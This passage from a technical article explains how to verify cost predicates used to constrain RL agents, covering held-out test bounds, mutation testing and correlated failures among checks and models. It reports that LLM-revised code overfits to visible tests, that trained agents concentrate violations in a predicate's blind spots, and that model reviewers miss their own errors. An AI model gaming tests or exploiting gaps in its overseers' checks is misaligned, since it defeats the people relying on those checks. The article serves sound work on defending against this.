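The bound loosens more when the feedback reveals more about the samples. If the feedback is only that a version failed, there are at most ten versions the model could write, whatever the samples contain: the first one, the one it writes after one failure, and so on. The chance that at least one version with a miss rate of $p$ or more passes is at most $10(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5% gives a bound on the miss rate of about 5% instead of 3%.

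PROCO's feedback includes the percentage of violations caught, so later versions of the predicate can depend on the samples in many more ways, and the 5% bound no longer holds. If the feedback included the missed states, the model could add a line of code for each one and pass without improving on any other state. An engineer who shows the model missed states to speed up a repair therefore needs fresh samples for the test.

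*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in general software. A language model fixed reported bugs in Python projects, and a tool using the same model wrote a test for each bug. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 fixes passed their test at the first attempt, but 50 of them (22%) failed hidden tests from the projects' developers. A feedback loop then revised the fixes that had not passed their test. Another 22 passed after revision, but 14 of those (64%) failed the hidden tests. One revised fix displayed the test's example correctly but failed on the invalid data in the hidden test. When the model was told only whether the test had passed, 8 of 14 fixes still failed the hidden tests.

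Harder bugs probably account for part of the difference between 22% and 64%, since the easy ones needed no revision. The tests were also imperfect. When Ahmed and colleagues gave the loop the developers' own tests instead, only 13 of 223 passing fixes (6%) broke something else. The simulator labels PROCO's samples, so they are more like the developers' tests than the generated tests.

The usual remedy is to keep some samples out of the feedback loop. An engineer with 100 violations could use 50 for feedback and 50 for one final test. The bound from the final test is 6%, higher than 3% but valid. If the predicate fails that test and the engineer changes the code in response, those 50 samples become tuning data too.

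### A trained agent visits different states

Even a bound from fresh samples applies only to the mix of violations in those samples, and the trained agent may produce a different mix. If each kind of violation makes up at most $k$ times as large a share of the agent's violations as of the sample's violations, then the share that the predicate misses is also at most $k$ times as large for the agent as for the sample.

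In the blind-sector example from the second section, the agent raised the share of its violations in that sector from 1 in 16 to 5 in 6, so $k$ was about 13 and a bound of 3% would become 40%. A test on 100 samples may well miss a hole that covers 1% of the recorded violations. If the agent commits all its violations in that hole, $k$ is 100 and the predicate detects none of them. Nobody knows $k$ before training, so a sample of recorded violations can't bound the agent's true cost.

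After a training run, the engineer can estimate the missed violations by sampling states from the agent's own drives on which the predicate returned 0 and having the simulator or a person label them. If none of 100 sampled states breaks the rule, up to 3% of all states where the predicate returned 0 could still break it. That is 30 steps in an episode of 1,000, more than the limit of 25 in the experiments by Ji and colleagues. With 600 clean samples, the bound falls to 5 steps. If the engineer fixes the predicate and trains again, the agent may visit different states, so the test needs a new sample.

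### Testing the checks with planted faults

Sampling estimates the error in one predicate, while mutation testing measures how well the checks catch faults. An engineer makes copies of a correct program, plants one fault in each, and runs the checks on these copies, which are called mutants. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the checks reject.

Some mutants behave the same as the original predicate, so they are not faulty. In the Push2 predicate, changing `obs[-48:-32]` to `obs[28:44]` selects the same 16 readings because the observation has 76 numbers. No test can or should reject this mutant. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent in this way, and no general method can identify them all.

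Mutation testing is more informative for a predicate than line coverage, the share of lines that a test suite runs. A single call runs every line of the short Push2 predicate, so one test gives full coverage. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025), about half of the generated tests found faults that all existing tests had missed but added no line coverage.

How well do planted faults stand in for real ones? *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) uses a score called the Ochiai coefficient, which compares the tests that fail on a mutant, $M$, with the tests that fail on a real bug, $B$:

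$$\frac{|M \cap B|}{\sqrt{|M|\,|B|}}$$

A mutant scores 1 if it fails exactly the same tests as the real bug. Suppose the real bug in Push2 is a hazard threshold of 0.95. A mutant with a threshold of 0.91 fails the same single unit test, the one with a hazard at 0.29 metres, so it scores 1. A mutant with "and" in place of "or" fails that test and two others, so it scores 0.58.

Evidence from general software is mixed on how well mutants stand in for real faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* describes them as a valid substitute in many settings, but warns that standard mutants may contain too many simple arithmetic and logic errors. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* cites work in which mutants written by language models behaved more like real bugs. It also proposes giving a model the code and its tests, and asking for a subtle bug that the tests miss.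 For Push2, this might produce the predicate that also reads the goal's radar, which passes the whole unit-test suite.

A check can still perform much better on planted faults than on natural ones, as Dong's model reviewer did on short Python functions.

### Six mutants of the Push2 predicate

The table below applies mutation testing to the Push2 predicate from the first section. It is a worked example derived by hand from the code, not experimental data. The unit tests are the first eight from the earlier suite, with every object in the same radar sector. The properties are the four that compare related states. The solver compares the code with the rule text on states where no pillar is in range, because the rule doesn't define "very close".

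| Mutant | Unit tests | Properties | 100 recorded violations | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed comparison | Caught: an empty floor costs 1 | Caught: a closer hazard turns 1 into 0 | Caught: hazards cost 0 | Caught |
| Box's slice read as hazards | Caught: a hazard at 0.10 m costs 0 | Caught: moving the box changes the cost | Almost certainly caught, unless the box is always close | Caught |
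| Threshold of 0.27 m | Caught: a hazard at 0.29 m costs 0 | Missed: the smaller zone behaves sensibly | Almost certainly caught: the missing ring is 19% of the zone | Caught |
| No pillar clause | Caught: a pillar at 0.30 m costs 0 | Missed: no property requires pillars to matter | Caught only if a sample involves a pillar alone | Missed |
| "And" for "or" | Caught: a hazard alone costs 0 | Missed: it treats related states consistently | Almost certainly caught: most hazards cost 0 | Caught |
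| Only one ray checked | Missed: all the tests use that ray | Caught: turning the robot changes the cost | Almost certainly caught: 15 of 16 directions cost 0 | Caught |

The unit tests catch five of the six mutants, the properties catch three, and together they catch all six. This is limited evidence about real faults, because all the mutants are one-line slips and the fault types were known when the tests were written. Even if the six were a random sample of real faults, the formula for a sample with no misses would give an upper bound of 39% on the share of faults that escape both checks.

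The table has no column for human or model review, because nobody can work out by hand what a reviewer will notice.

### When checks miss the same faults

Suppose two checks each catch 60% of faulty predicates. If their misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the faulty predicates pass both checks. If both checks miss exactly the same predicates, the second adds nothing and 40% get through.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula for a program's author and its checker that also fits two checks. Let $t_1(x)$ and $t_2(x)$ be the chances that each check misses fault $x$. If chance affects the checks separately on any given fault, then

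$$P(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[t_1]\,\mathbb{E}[t_2] + \text{Cov}(t_1, t_2)$$

The covariance is positive when faults that are hard for one check also tend to be hard for the other. Suppose half of all faults are easy and both checks always catch them, while each check catches only 20% of the hard half. Each check catches 60% of faults overall, but both miss 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32%. That is twice the 16% expected if the misses were independent, even though neither check influences the other.

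The covariance can also be negative. In the Push2 table, the unit tests miss one mutant in six and the properties miss three in six. If these misses were independent, about 8% of mutants would get past both checks. None do, because the two checks test for different things.

### Programs that fail together

The classic experiment on this problem is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Engineers had proposed running several independently written versions of a program and taking a majority vote, assuming that different versions would fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. The program resembles a cost predicate in that it takes radar data, computes 15 yes-or-no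 conditions, such as whether some points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and returns a decision on whether to launch.

Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all of them on a million more and compared the results with a trusted version. Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) on the blog Shape of Code. On two of the tests, eight versions failed at once.

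About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. Several students, for instance, checked for only one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) at which three points lie on a line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the shared ones. They did not blame the specification, which earlier use had already improved. The possibility that testing leaves shared faults matters for cost predicates, because a fault that survives the first checks may be one that later checks also tend to miss.

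The result comes from one small program. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the same specification (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

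Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed most failures that were unique to one program, but couldn't remove those shared by at least two of the three.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. For groups of programs from a single model, the share was less than 30%. The problems had precise specifications, so vague wording can't be the only cause of shared failures.

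Models also tend to make the same mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one model was right on 98%.

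A cost predicate has only two possible outputs, so two generated predicates that are both wrong about a state must give the same output. Comparing them therefore can't reveal the error.

### Do different kinds of checks overlap less?

The table compares the number of faults missed in three experiments with the number expected if misses were independent. All three experiments come from general software or scientific data.

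| Checks | Faults | Missed by each | Missed by all, if independent | Actually missed by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule-based program and a model reviewer, both checking scientific data (Dong) | 140 | 48 and 75 | 26 | 28 |
| Property-based and example-based tests by one model (Tanaka and colleagues) | 16 | 5 and 5 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Eight readings by one model reviewer (Dong) | 110 | About 98 per reading | 44 | 77 |

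The rule-based program and the model reviewer were nearly independent. Dong had the program written from the data's documentation, so it worked completely differently from the reviewer. Repeated readings by the same reviewer overlapped the most. The sample from Tanaka and colleagues is too small to support much of a conclusion.

Using a different model for the second review may help somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 43% of 150 planted errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 57%. But this combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the different model, so the gain may have come from the different model being better at finding errors.

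*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows that adding reviewers with shared blind spots improves error detection only up to a limit. It also cites an experiment in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their own work, although they caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

### Spending a limited budget

No experiment has compared ways of dividing a budget for checking cost predicates. For a short predicate like Push2's, with a simulator available, the calculations above suggest this order:

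1. Ask the rule's author about anything the text leaves open. A second predicate, a test suite and a reviewer can all inherit the same misreading, so running more of them won't help. In Push2, the main question is how close "very close" is.
2. Record a few observations from the simulator together with the true distances. An error in the description of the observation can also mislead every check that relies on it, as the reversed radar formula did.
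3. Write unit tests and properties, and run the solver on any clause that has a number. These take little computing time and miss different faults. Then plant some mutants, including a few that a model has designed to pass the tests, and add a test for each one that gets through.
4. Have a model from another developer review the code once or twice, and require a concrete state for each objection. Further readings mostly repeat the same catches and add false alarms.
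5. Test the predicate on labelled violations, with some for each clause and from many different drives. Keep at least 100 for a single final test.
6. Save most of the remaining labels for states that the trained agent visits. If there are too few for both, it makes sense to take them from the feedback set in step 5, because only the agent's own states can put a bound on its true cost.
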